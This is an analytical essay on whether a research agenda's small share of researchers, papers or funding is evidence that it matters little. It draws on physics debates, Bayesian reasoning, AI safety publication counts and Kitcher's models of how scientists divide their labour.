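# Can a research agenda's small share of a field count as evidence that it matters little?

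## The argument from small share and what would make it evidence

The argument from small share is that a line of research matters little because few people work on it, it produces few papers, or it has achieved little so far. Scientists make it about rival theories, funders about grant applications, and students about possible thesis topics. Critics made it about early research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. The argument is attractive partly because it requires only a count and no knowledge of the research itself.

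A clear example comes from physics, which still lacks a tested quantum theory of gravity. Many of the physicists looking for one work on string theory, which replaces point particles with vibrating strings. A smaller group works on loop quantum gravity, which applies quantum theory directly to the geometry of space. *Loopy conference about as large as the stringy one*, an unsigned blog post from July 2015, attacked the smaller group. Its author objected to the physics, but added that readers who could not follow the objections could check some numbers instead. Google Scholar returned 240,000 hits for string theory and 8,660 for loop quantum gravity, and the author thought that even this gap understated the difference in value.

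Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The agenda has a small share of its field.
2. Fields give important work a large share.
3. So the agenda matters little.

A research agenda is a set of related questions and methods that an identifiable group pursues. Its share is its part of the field's researchers, publications or funding. This share depends on how the field is defined, so a group that looks tiny within physics may make up a good part of the research on quantum gravity. An agenda's importance is how much people would gain from a solution to the problem it addresses.

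Counting is enough to establish that an agenda is small. It is much harder to establish that fields give important work a large share (the allocation premise). If the premise allows no exceptions, the argument is valid but the premise is false. Adding "usually" makes the premise plausible, but the argument then becomes one about probabilities. A similar everyday thought is the title of Sanford Goldberg's essay *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011), and it is reasonable when somebody would have learned the news and has had time to pass it on.

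### Grounds for the allocation premise

People seldom state the allocation premise, but physicists did in 2006 and 2007, after Lee Smolin and Peter Woit wrote books arguing that string theory had largely failed and that too many theorists stayed with it. Sean Carroll replied in *The String Theory Backlash* (2006) that physics departments favour string theory because it is the most promising route in "the considered judgment of a large number of smart people". Joseph Polchinski, a string theorist, gave two reasons to trust that judgement. In *All Strung Out?*, his review of both books, he wrote that theorists can cross into other areas of physics and "would emigrate" if they saw a better use of their time. In *Science or Sociology?* (2007), his open letter to Smolin, he wrote that the people who stay differ widely in experience and taste. If theorists can move, those who notice something better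 can act on it, and if they differ, a headcount is more likely to add up separate judgements than to repeat one.

Comments under Carroll's post raise problems for both reasons. One graduate student described a colleague who chose string theory partly because "That many very smart people probably aren't all wrong." The next student who judges the theory by its number of supporters will count him, although his choice added little independent judgement. The physicist Jacques Distler agreed that a sample of nine high-energy theory groups employed no quantum gravity theorists outside string theory, but said that anyone looking in 1980, before string theory took off, would have found none either. He explained that departments hire string theorists partly because their work is useful to colleagues in neighbouring specialties. If so, a share of zero reflects what a department wants from a colleague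 as much as what its members think of the rival theories.

String theory was once a small agenda itself. Polchinski recalls a small group whose odd idea attracted little attention at first, and Carroll describes Michael Green and John Schwarz working for years almost alone, until a calculation in September 1984 convinced their colleagues. A physicist who applied the argument from small share in 1983 would have dismissed the programme that soon dominated the subject. Carroll concludes instead that the way for a small agenda to grow is to find a good result, since one such result brought people in fast. He is right about cases where a single calculation can settle doubts and colleagues can check it, but some ideas have waited decades for recognition.

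A physicist can reject a small agenda on its content, without counting its researchers. Edward Witten called string theory "the only idea about quantum gravity with any substance", in an interview that Peter Woit quotes in *Conversations on Quantum Gravity*, a blog post on a book of interviews with the same title. Whether or not he is right, Witten was judging the ideas themselves. A headcount is evidence only to the extent that it indirectly summarizes many such judgements. That summary does have some value. *Lost in Math?* (2019), a review of Sabine Hossenfelder's book of that name, points out that even experts who know a programme's technicalities equally well weigh its prospects differently. The reviewer therefore gives communal judgements more weight than individual ones in choosing what to pursue.

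### Few researchers, few papers, little success

The three forms of the argument can give different results for the same agenda. The 2015 post counted 192 participants at that year's loop quantum gravity conference and 283 at the string theory one. The smaller group was therefore about two thirds the size of the larger by attendance, but about one twenty-eighth by papers. The post guessed that weighting by citations would make the ratio 300 to 1. On success, it complained that the loop quantum gravity conference listed the same nine subtopics it would have listed ten or twenty years earlier.

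The author accepted the poor paper count as evidence but dismissed the respectable headcount, arguing that careless funders were paying people to do worthless work. This is coherent as a charge of low productivity, but it weakens the allocation premise. If funders will support 192 people in doing worthless work, their money does not follow importance very closely, and a small share of it is weaker evidence that an agenda matters little.

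Each form of the argument also needs its own assumption. A small number of researchers is evidence that an agenda matters little only if people choose topics largely by importance. A small number of publications is evidence only if, in addition, a typical researcher on one agenda publishes about as much as on another, which is doubtful where one group writes short calculations and the other long monographs. Little success is evidence only if people have worked on the agenda enough to find out what it can achieve.

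The three observations also overlap, so a critic who lists them as separate points against an agenda is largely counting its size three times. Thirty people will normally write fewer papers and solve fewer problems than three thousand, whatever the merits of their topic.

### Four different conclusions

"Matters little" is vague, and people draw at least four conclusions from smallness:

- The problem is unimportant.
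- The agenda's claims are false.
- The problem is intractable, meaning that extra work would bring little progress on it.
- One more researcher would add little, given what others are already doing.

In a discussion of how to choose clinical research, the Petrie-Flom Center (2022), a health law centre at Harvard, separates three of the questions involved: how many people a problem affects and how badly, whether enough talented people already work on it, and whether readers of the resulting paper could do anything about it. The answers can differ completely. A disease may kill millions while nobody has a useful idea about how to attack it. Researchers who stay away from it are then behaving sensibly, and their absence is evidence about the disease's tractability, so a critic would be wrong to cite it to show that the disease is minor.

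Before concluding that a problem is unimportant, a critic has to count everyone who works on it, by whatever method, not just those pursuing one agenda. Modified Newtonian Dynamics, or MOND, shows how much the two counts can differ. Stars in the outer parts of spiral galaxies orbit faster than the visible matter can account for. Nobody disputes the observations, and most astrophysicists explain them by dark matter, unseen material whose gravity holds the stars in. MOND instead changes the law of gravity at very low accelerations. Helbig, an astronomer with no stake in either side, writes in *Sonne und MOND* that the MOND community consists of "perhaps a few dozen people", a tiny share of astrophysics. Other astrophysicists have declined to join one proposed answer without dismissing the question, so the small size of the MOND community gives no reason to think that the motions of galaxies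 are a minor matter.

A small share is only indirect evidence that MOND is false, because a headcount measures what scientists choose to work on, and they need not believe what they work on. Philosophers of science distinguish accepting a theory from pursuing it. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, illustrates the difference with Copernicus, following a reading by Eli Lichtenstein. When Copernicus took up the idea that the Earth moves around the Sun, nobody had yet developed it into a complete system that an astronomer could accept. He judged that further repairs were unlikely to make the old Earth-centred models both simpler and more accurate, and that a new starting point might do better. A count of the sixteenth-century astronomers working on his idea would have been better evidence of how many shared that expectation than of whether the Earth moves.

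Whether a theory deserves pursuit also depends on the alternatives. Fischer notes that a fruitful theory may not deserve a scientist's effort if others are more fruitful, and that a rather barren one may deserve it if nothing better is available. An agenda's share of a field reflects this comparison, since one agenda can gain share only if others lose it. An agenda can therefore be well worth pursuing and still stay small because its rivals looked better. Vaccines based on messenger RNA may be an example. According to the Petrie-Flom Center, many scientists a decade earlier liked the idea of making vaccines this way but ranked other projects above it.

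Of the conclusions drawn from an agenda's small share, the least supported is that one more researcher would add little. On most problems, each additional researcher adds less than the one before, so the thirtieth person on a problem adds more than the three-thousandth, other things being equal. A critic who wants to discourage a newcomer has to show that other things are not equal, for instance that the thirty have no workable method.

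### When smallness counts as evidence

A small share supports a critic's conclusion, whichever it is, only if a small share is more probable when the conclusion is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this support by dividing the probability of an observation if a claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the observation is not evidence either way. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the stronger the evidence.

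In *Absence of Evidence*, Allen Downey considers whether unicorns exist. People have explored most of the world's land, so he puts the chance that they would have found unicorns, if there were any, at 99%. Finding none is then 100 times as probable if unicorns don't exist (100%) as if they do (1%). A gap in the fossil record is much weaker evidence that an animal never lived. Animals rarely leave fossils, so a missing fossil is almost as probable if the animal lived as if it never did. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the fossil case to show that an absence can be strong or very weak evidence, depending on how reliably the thing would have left a sign.

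Whether an agenda's small share is evidence that it matters little depends on why researchers stayed away. According to *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, a speaker's silence suggests that a claim is false when the speaker would have liked to make it but was held back by the need to be accurate. Researchers are comparable to that speaker if they had every incentive to join an agenda, looked into it and declined, but not if they never looked. Some of the distance between mainstream astrophysics and MOND seems to exist because researchers haven't looked. Helbig says that many experts on the standard cosmological model have had no need to investigate the galaxy data behind MOND, because their own work has only just reached those scales.

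### A thousand agendas

Suppose a field has 1,000 agendas and 50 of them matter greatly. An observer who knows nothing else about an agenda should give it a 5% chance of being one of the 50. This 5% is the base rate, or how common something is in a group.

Now suppose that 25 of the 50 important agendas are small, and so are 855 of the other 950. Of the 880 small agendas, 25 matter greatly, or 2.8%. The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. An important agenda has a 50% chance of being small and any other agenda a 90% chance, so the ratio for the claim that the agenda matters greatly is 50/90, or about 0.56. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 19 by 0.56 gives odds of about 1 to 34, a probability of 2.8%.

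Researchers in another field might overlook important work less often, so only 5 of the 50 important agendas are small. In a third field, size might have nothing to do with importance, so 90% of the important agendas are small, as are 90% of the rest.

| Small agendas among the 50 that matter greatly | Small agendas among the other 950 | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a small agenda matters greatly | Chance that a large agenda matters greatly |
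|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 855 | 0.56 | 2.8% | 20.8% |
| 5 | 855 | 0.11 | 0.6% | 32.1% |
| 45 | 855 | 1 | 5% | 5% |

In all three fields, at least 95% of small agendas do not matter greatly, even in the field where size is unrelated to importance. So a critic who says that most small agendas matter little is almost certainly right, but is mainly reporting a base rate. Most large agendas do not matter greatly either, even in the field where important work is least often overlooked. The claim that an agenda's smallness *shows* that it matters little is a different one, about how researchers and funders allocate their attention, and it needs evidence that they seldom leave important work small.

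The two claims are easy to confuse because both lead to the same low probability that an agenda is important. In the field with 25 small but important agendas, an observer who hears that an agenda is small should lower that probability from 5% to 2.8%. Most of the observer's pessimism therefore comes from the low starting probability rather than the agenda's size. Nobody has counted the important agendas in a real field, and the true figures could lie well outside the range in the table.

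The right-hand column shows that if smallness lowers the chance, largeness has to raise it, because the 5% starting figure is an average of the chances for small and large agendas, weighted by how many there are of each. Yudkowsky's essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, which contains the fossil passage, describes a notorious breach of this rule. In February 1942, Earl Warren told a congressional hearing that the lack of any sabotage by Japanese-Americans was the most ominous sign that sabotage was coming. A critic who counts having few researchers against one agenda, and then dismisses another agenda's many researchers as a fashion, risks the same error unless there is separate evidence that they are following one.

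In *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, Eva and Hartmann (2017) analyze a closely related argument, that a claim is probably false because nobody has found a good reason for it. They prove that the failure to find a reason lowers the claim's probability under a few conditions. The reasoner must be unsure how many good reasons exist. A larger number of good reasons must make a search less likely to come up empty and the claim more probable. Once the reasoner knows how many good reasons there are, the failed search must provide no further evidence about the claim.

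The proof also works for small shares if we replace "good reasons for the claim" with "good reasons to think the agenda important", and "nobody has found one" with "few people have joined". It then requires that good reasons draw people in. This requirement fails where researchers choose topics for unrelated reasons, which is the case in the bottom row of the table. Because of the condition about knowing the reasons, a specialist who has weighed the case for an agenda should learn little from a headcount, and nothing if they weighed it completely, while an outsider may learn something.

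Eva and Hartmann also warn against "selective epistemic vision", which means noticing that nobody has argued for a claim while ignoring that nobody has argued against it. This mistake is easy to make about a small agenda. An agenda with thirty researchers will have produced few results in its favour, but few people will usually have tried seriously to refute it either, because refuting it is also work that somebody has to choose to do.

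## How a research agenda's share is counted

To show that an agenda has a small share, a critic has to decide what belongs to the agenda, what belongs to the field, and whether to count people, papers, citations or money. AI safety shows how much these decisions matter, because several groups have made them differently when counting it. The term covers research on preventing AI systems from causing unintended harm, including alignment.

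The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research publications. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, researchers published about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023, and output grew by 312% over that period. Safety still made up only about 2% of AI research, because the whole field was growing too.

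ETO deliberately defines AI safety research broadly, as any research focused on making AI systems work as intended in real use, with minimal harmful side effects. This includes work on bias, on explaining a system's decisions, and on robustness to unusual or malicious inputs. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* noted that some people in AI safety criticize using the term this broadly and others welcome it. The definition still leaves out most policy research, and an article is less likely to qualify if its main contribution is to reframe a problem or set out questions for later work. Young agendas produce many such articles, so even this definition can undercount them.

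ETO's staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. ETO's *Documentation* reports that when two people labelled the same articles, they agreed on 75% of them. In a test against the human labels, 73% of the articles the classifier marked as safety research were safety research, and it found 80% of the safety articles. If it did equally well on the whole literature, the two kinds of error would nearly cancel, and the true number would be about 41,000. It probably did worse, because ETO took some of the hand-labelled articles from conferences and workshops relevant to safety. Where safety articles are rarer, a larger share of the articles the classifier marks will be false positives, so its count of 45,000 is more likely to be too high than too low.

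A count from 2026 used a narrower definition of safety and a much smaller field. A language model classified all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. It put papers on fairness, truthfulness and explaining decisions in separate classes, but counted interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, as safety. Safety accounted for 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total. Its yearly share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

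The narrower definition gives a smaller share, as expected. From 2019 to 2024, the conferences accepted 585 safety papers out of 31,566, or 1.9%. For the same six years, ETO's online dashboard, the Research Almanac, lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors. It gives these as 21% of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine as roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles and a safety share of nearly 3%. The two shares are similar, but one represents 585 papers and the other about 56,000. Someone who knows only that safety was 2% or 3% of its field could misjudge the number of safety papers by a factor of about 100.

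### Choosing the field

The argument from small share assumes that a headcount reflects researchers' judgements, so the count should include only people who could have worked on the agenda. For this purpose, the three conferences are a better denominator than ETO's 2 million AI articles, because most authors at the conferences probably could have worked on safety. ETO's articles include a great many by people who were hardly in a position to, such as radiologists testing image classifiers on chest scans. These articles lower safety's share even though their authors never decided against safety research.

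The choice matters even more with money. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts US public spending on AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year, and US private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the philanthropic funder Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025. If all of that went to AI safety, it would equal about 3.5% of average annual public spending, or 0.02% of private investment in 2025. Much of the private money pays for computers and commercial products, so a critic who cites the 0.02% is comparing research grants with a total that includes much besides research.

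A share of staff also depends on which employees are counted. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates the safety teams' share of all employees at five large AI companies, with figures ranging from under 1% to under 5%. Those totals include salespeople and lawyers, so the safety teams' share of research staff would be higher.

Safety has a larger share of AI citations than of AI articles. In the 2018–2023 data, the average safety article had 28 citations and the average AI article 16, so the 2% of articles on safety received about 3.5% of the citations. That share is more impressive than it looks, because articles on a fast-growing topic are newer and have had less time to collect citations. But in the Almanac's later figures, 1,643 highly cited articles received about two thirds of all citations to safety articles with American authors. A citation share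 therefore mostly measures how widely researchers used a small number of papers, and is a poor measure of how many people chose the topic.

### Share, size and growth

The conference figures show how one set of data can support quite different descriptions of an agenda.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Papers on everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,692 |
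| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,643 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,518 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,535 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 11,505 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 10,980 |

Between 2019 and 2025, the last complete year, the number of safety papers grew 83-fold and their share 18-fold. Over the same period, the conferences added twelve papers on other subjects for every one on safety, so the gap in the number of papers widened even as safety's share rose. The 2026 count of 999 safety papers predates that year's NeurIPS, so it is too low as a yearly total. The 8.3% share should be less affected, since safety's share is similar at all three conferences.

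Percentage growth is also a poor guide to a topic's size when the topic started tiny. A topic that goes from one paper to ten has grown by 900%. ETO reports a lower figure, 886% between 2019 and 2024, for research on large language models, which has more than 130,000 articles.

ETO's 2% figure pools six years, which hides a rise in safety's yearly share. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, also gave 2%, for 2017 to 2022, but the two editions have five of their six years in common, so the figure could hardly have changed much. Within the earlier period, safety research grew by 315%, while AI research as a whole grew by 121%, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. Safety's output therefore multiplied by 4.15 and the field's by 2.21, so safety's yearly share nearly doubled, for example from 1.3% to 2.4%. The latest year is better evidence of what researchers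 think of an agenda now than a six-year average.

### Defining the agenda

The conference count divides its 2,328 safety papers into 17 topics. The largest is interpretability, with 657. Agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what it is to be an agent with goals, has 27, and AI welfare, the study of whether AI systems have interests of their own, has 2.

Interpretability is 28% of safety research by this count, but only 1.2% of all the accepted papers. Agent foundations is 1.2% of safety research. So a critic could truthfully give the largest topic in AI safety and one of the smaller ones the same share, by measuring the first against all accepted papers and the second against safety research alone.

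Any agenda will look small if the critic defines it narrowly enough. When someone divides a field into 1,000 agendas, their average share is 0.1%, whatever researchers think of them. ETO's classification splits nine research fields into 102 subfields and then into 706 topics. If each article had one label, moving from subfields to topics would cut the average share by a factor of about seven. The fair comparison is with agendas defined at the same level of detail. An agenda with 0.1% of AI research is tiny next to computer vision, which has 32% in ETO's figures for 2017 to 2022, but it may be ordinary next to a single technique within computer vision.

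Some boundaries between research areas are hard to draw at any level. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) looked for groups of papers that cite one another and found eight with a lot of safety research, containing 15,197 papers in total. The biggest group, with 4,406, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. They warned that other relevant work probably lay outside these groups. For instance, a paper on reward learning, in which a system learns what its goal should be, may be grouped with ordinary reinforcement learning papers because it uses their methods. An agenda that succeeds in spreading to neighbouring fields can therefore lose papers from its count as a result.

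### The topic and the group

So far the numerator has been all work on a topic, whoever does it. But a research agenda also belongs to an identifiable group, and the group and the topic can grow at very different rates. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which counts people at organizations that work on safety, estimates the equivalent of about 600 full-time technical researchers in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. Over those three years, the number of safety papers at the conferences rose more than fifteenfold, from 48 to 744. If the same community had written them all, its output per researcher would have risen nearly eightfold, which is hard to believe.

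Most of the new safety papers had no connection to any group on a list of safety organizations, training programmes and funders, which also includes large laboratories such as Google DeepMind. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a connection. In 2026, 150 of the 954 with available full text did. The number of connected papers grew thirtyfold, but their share of the safety papers fell from more than half to about a sixth. The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, too few to explain the fall.

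The group's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.2% to about 1.3%, while the topic's share reached 8.3%. Critics who say the field has no interest in the *questions* should use the topic's share, while those who criticize this community's methods could use the group's, though outsiders may have adopted some of those methods too.

The outsiders may have come to share the community's concerns, or some may have begun to describe familiar work on robustness as safety. The language model classified papers by their titles and abstracts alone, so a change in vocabulary could raise the count without any change in the research.

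The headcounts also have problems. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* bases its figure for each organization on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, but the final number is what it calls an intuitive guess. Its growth model assumes that every organization has had its present size since it was founded, which overstates the early field's size and understates its growth. The analysis also leaves out people who work on safety part of the time. Arb Research counts more than 500 people as working "in some sense" on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model step by step until its output improves. Most of them are in the teams that refine AI companies' models after the initial training. Adding them all to the 600 would nearly double the field.

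### Work that publication counts miss

Counts miss more of some agendas' work than of others', which distorts the shares. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the Almanac covers only public research in English, and military and commercial work may never be written up at all. The Almanac has about 23,000 articles on autonomy, including self-driving technology, less than half as many as on AI safety. Car makers have good commercial reasons to keep results to themselves, and few people would conclude from these counts that self-driving cars matter less to the industry than AI safety does.

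AI companies also keep much of their work private. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) used a language model to classify, by title, 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic, which has a reputation as the most safety-minded of the three. Commenters pointed out that Finke had missed many of Anthropic's safety posts, which are on a separate site, and said that the companies rarely publish research that improves their best models. Missing the posts makes safety's share of the work look smaller than it is, while the unpublished research makes it look larger. Because the errors run in both directions, even the apparent decline at Anthropic is weak evidence of how its researchers spend their time. Finke acknowledges this, suggesting that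 Anthropic's product teams may simply have started to publish more.

Conference counts leave out rejected papers, workshop papers, preprints and blog posts. Counts that follow citations can miss work with few links to the papers they start from. The 2026 post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 papers and gathered every paper that cited at least three of them. Claude, Anthropic's language model, then selected those clearly about safety. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers, but its creator says that the method favours work closely connected to the starting papers and underrepresents blog posts. A small group whose members mostly cite each other could be missing entirely.

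Small agendas often publish in these other places. Arb Research, which counts blog posts as well as papers, lists essays and a report on a fellowship among the year's output in agent foundations. Another example is AI control, the study of how to safely get useful work from a system that may be trying to sabotage that work. The conferences had accepted only nine papers on control by 2026, about 0.4% of their safety papers. Yet Arb Research names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute among the organizations working on it.

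## When researchers' attention would follow importance

Even a careful count supports the argument from small share only if fields give important work a large share (the allocation premise). The best case for this premise starts from the fact that researchers want to make discoveries, and most also want credit for them. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider list forms this credit takes, such as a Nobel Prize, election to an academy, a result named after the discoverer, and the attention of graduate students. They also cite the sociologist Robert Merton's observation that normally dignified scientists will fight "tooth and nail" over who made a discovery.

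Important discoveries generally bring more credit than minor ones, so researchers who notice an important open question that somebody could answer can be expected to start working on it. As more of them do, each has a smaller chance of being first, and eventually a newcomer would do better to choose another question. If people choose their work this way, an important question should continue to have few researchers only when nobody can see how to make progress on it, or when a few people are enough to answer it.

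### The comparison with a market

Economists make a similar argument about share prices. Traders who know that a share is worth more than its price will buy it, which pushes the price up until the share is no longer underpriced. In an efficient market, prices already reflect what traders know, so an amateur who thinks she has found an underpriced share is probably wrong. Gregory Lewis, in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), imagines a mother who plans to make easy money by betting that Google's shares will fall. Her child could point out that she would be betting against hedge funds with more data, better information and relevant experience.

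A student who thinks a whole field has overlooked an important question is in much the same position. Hundreds of specialists had a reason to look for such questions, and they know more than the student about which ones have answers. The student may still be right, but needs to explain why the specialists didn't pursue the question.

However, the comparison with markets supports a narrower conclusion than the allocation premise. Traders compete away unusually good returns without making all companies the same size. In an efficient market, shares in a small company are as good a buy as shares in a giant one, allowing for risk, so small size alone is no reason to avoid them. In the same way, competition among researchers would remove unusually good opportunities for the next person, but it would not make the number of people working on each question proportional to the question's importance.

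### Deferring to experts

Lewis's essay defends a policy he calls epistemic modesty, and the advice about day trading is one instance of it. He argues that on almost any question, people should base their beliefs mainly on the balance of opinion among their equals and superiors, and give their own conviction no more weight than that of any one equal.

Lewis's main argument is about symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges of trees and have told each other everything they noticed about one particular tree. Adam still thinks there is an 80% chance it is an oak, while Beatrice thinks 40%. An outsider who knows only this has no reason to favour either and should say 60%. Adam and Beatrice also know they are equally good judges, so Lewis concludes that they should say 60% too. The average improves with more judges. If their errors are independent and centred on the truth, the typical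 error of the average of 100 guesses is one tenth that of a single guess. Specialists deserve more weight than others because they have more information and have thought about it for longer.

If a newcomer replies that the specialists are biased or follow fashion, Lewis asks, "How are you better?" Showing that a field is biased is not enough, since the newcomer may share the bias, or the specialists' knowledge may outweigh it. From watching people with a reputation for being right against the consensus, Lewis has the impression that they beat chance but are still wrong more often than right, though he doesn't support this with a count.

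This is a good argument for taking seriously what experts believe about a small agenda, but it is sometimes hard to tell who the experts are. Lewis gives the example of somebody in the early 1940s who wondered whether explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful were on the way. Explosives experts would mostly have said no, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Some topics have hardly any experts, as Lewis says of his own work at the time on biological risks that could cause a global catastrophe. In such cases he suggests imagining what a large number of reasonable people would conclude if they studied the matter. This is a useful check on overconfidence, but it relies on a guess, since no such group has studied the matter.

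Deferring to the consensus about what to believe also doesn't settle what to work on. Lewis accepts that if everybody merely deferred, nobody would discover anything. He proposes that researchers develop the view that seems right to them while admitting that, all things considered, the consensus is more likely to be correct. A researcher can therefore reasonably spend years on an idea that will probably fail. Philosophers of science have tried to work out mathematically how many researchers *should* do so.

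### Kitcher's chemists

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines a community of chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs of it, or they can guess and build models. They all agree that a chemist who uses X-rays has the better chance of success, so they all use X-rays. They have still not found the structure, because in Kitcher's story only the models could have revealed it.

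In the simpler version of his model, a method with n people has a probability of success of p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the method's probability of success with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly additional people bring it close to that limit. Each additional person adds less than the one before. Kitcher assumes that the chemists can recognize a correct answer and, to keep the algebra short, that at most one method will deliver it. The community's chance of success is then the sum of the two methods' chances. With N chemists in total, the best number to put on method 1 is

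n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

as long as this lies between 0 and N. At that point, moving one more chemist in either direction would not help.

Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.1 for both methods, and the limits are 60% for X-rays and 30% for models. If all of them use X-rays, the community has a 60% chance of finding the structure. If they split according to the formula, with about 53 using X-rays and 47 using models, the chance rises to 89%. X-rays are twice as promising as models but should get only slightly more people, because 47 people are enough to bring models close to their 30% limit.

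Kitcher then replaces these high-minded chemists with selfish ones, who care only about winning a prize for the discovery. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize. A selfish chemist therefore looks at a method's chance of success *divided by the number of people using it*, and will leave a crowded method for a less promising one with fewer rivals. When k is large enough, the chemists settle near

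n* = p₁N / (p₁ + p₂)

which puts 67 of them on X-rays in the example. An exact calculation gives 68, and the community's chance of success is then also about 89%, less than one percentage point below the best possible. Selfish chemists who know the odds thus do nearly as well as a perfect planner, and far better than colleagues who all choose the most promising method.

The theory comes closest to the allocation premise in this case. The selfish chemists divide themselves roughly in proportion to the methods' prospects, so a method half as promising as another attracts about half as many chemists, and its small share accurately reflects its poorer prospects.

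The result depends on the first few people being the most productive. Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass, where a handful of people achieve very little and progress speeds up as more join. Suppose each method now needs 30 people to reach its full potential. Any split with at least 30 on each side gives a 90% chance of success. But if all 100 begin with X-rays, each has a 0.6% chance of winning the prize, and anyone who left alone to build models would have only about 0.1%. With the curve Kitcher uses, at least eight people would have to leave together to improve their chances. He suggests that laboratory directors can help, because when they change direction their whole group follows. Without such coordination, fully informed and ambitious chemists will all stay with X-rays when at least 30 of them should be building models.

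### The priority rule

In Kitcher's story, the prize goes to whoever finds the structure. The philosopher of science Michael Strevens has argued that science's actual system of credit, the priority rule, works in a similar way and benefits society. In a passage that Rubin and Schneider quote, he defines the rule as rewarding scientists for what they achieve, regardless of effort or talent, and counting only the first discovery of something as an achievement.

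The rule can spread scientists across projects, as Weisberg (2010) explains in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, even though it looks harsh on a team that finishes a week late. Scientists who want credit need their project to succeed, which attracts them to the most promising one, but they also need to finish first, which attracts them to projects with fewer competitors. As a result, the most promising project gets the most people but not all of them.

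Strevens compares the priority rule with others that a community might use. One alternative, which he calls Marge, rewards scientists by how much they raise their own project's chance of success, according to Muldoon and Weisberg's *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (2011). Marge would lead people to go wherever they add most, but it rewards contributions to a second success as generously as contributions to a first one. Strevens's *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) argues that the priority rule is especially suitable where later successes bring society little extra benefit, as is usual in science.

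Suppose now that both of the chemists' methods might work, independently of each other, and that finding the same structure a second way is worthless. A success with models would then be wasted about 60% of the time, because X-rays would have found the answer too. A success with X-rays would be wasted only about 30% of the time. The best number of chemists to work on X-rays therefore rises slightly, from 53 to 56. Marge does not account for this duplication, whereas the priority rule gives researchers a reason to avoid projects that are likely to come second.

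In a later paper, *Herding and the quest for credit*, Strevens (2013) describes the outcome as "something close to a socially optimal distribution" of scientists. If all goes well, they explore promising new ideas, ignore unpromising ones, and stop adding resources to fashionable ideas that already have too many. A critic who relies on the allocation premise must assume that fields work roughly like this.

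These models make strong assumptions. Muldoon and Weisberg point out that the modeled scientists choose from a fixed list of projects, rationally pursue their own rewards, and know both how many colleagues work on each project and how each project's chance of success depends on its staff. Real scientists know much less. In most of Muldoon and Weisberg's simulations, too many scientists chose the easier project when their knowledge was limited.

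Even when the assumptions hold, the models apply to a slightly different question from the one a critic usually asks. *Diversity, rationality, and the division of cognitive labor* notes that they suppose scientists already have a problem and are choosing how to attack it. Two methods for finding the same structure lead to the same reward, so they differ only in their chances of success. But research agendas often address different problems, and solving one may be worth far more than solving another. Kitcher discusses how people are divided between fields only at the end of his paper, where he remarks that the difficulty of retraining may interfere.

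### A hundred researchers and two problems

Kitcher's curve can also represent this choice. Suppose n people working on a problem produce value V(1 − e^(−kn)). V is the value of a complete solution, so it measures the problem's importance. As before, k measures how quickly additional people bring the work close to completion.

A hypothetical field has 100 researchers and two problems. Problem 1 is modestly important (V = 1) and yields slowly (k = 0.02), so one researcher would obtain about 2% of its value and fifty would obtain 63%. Problem 2 is ten times as important (V = 10) and yields much faster (k = 1), so a single researcher would obtain 63% of its value.

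A planner who assigned people by importance alone would put 91 people on problem 2 and 9 on problem 1, for a total value of 10.16. The best allocation puts 8 people on problem 2 and 92 on problem 1, for a total of 10.84. Eight people obtain more than 99.9% of the value of problem 2, so the planner's other 83 would add almost nothing.

To find the best allocation, the planner has to compare what one more person would add to each problem. For a problem with n people, this marginal return is approximately Vke^(−kn), the slope of the curve at that point. If the marginal return were higher on one problem than on the other, moving somebody there would increase the total. At the best allocation, no such move is left, so the marginal returns must be equal:

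V₁k₁e^(−k₁n₁) = V₂k₂e^(−k₂n₂)

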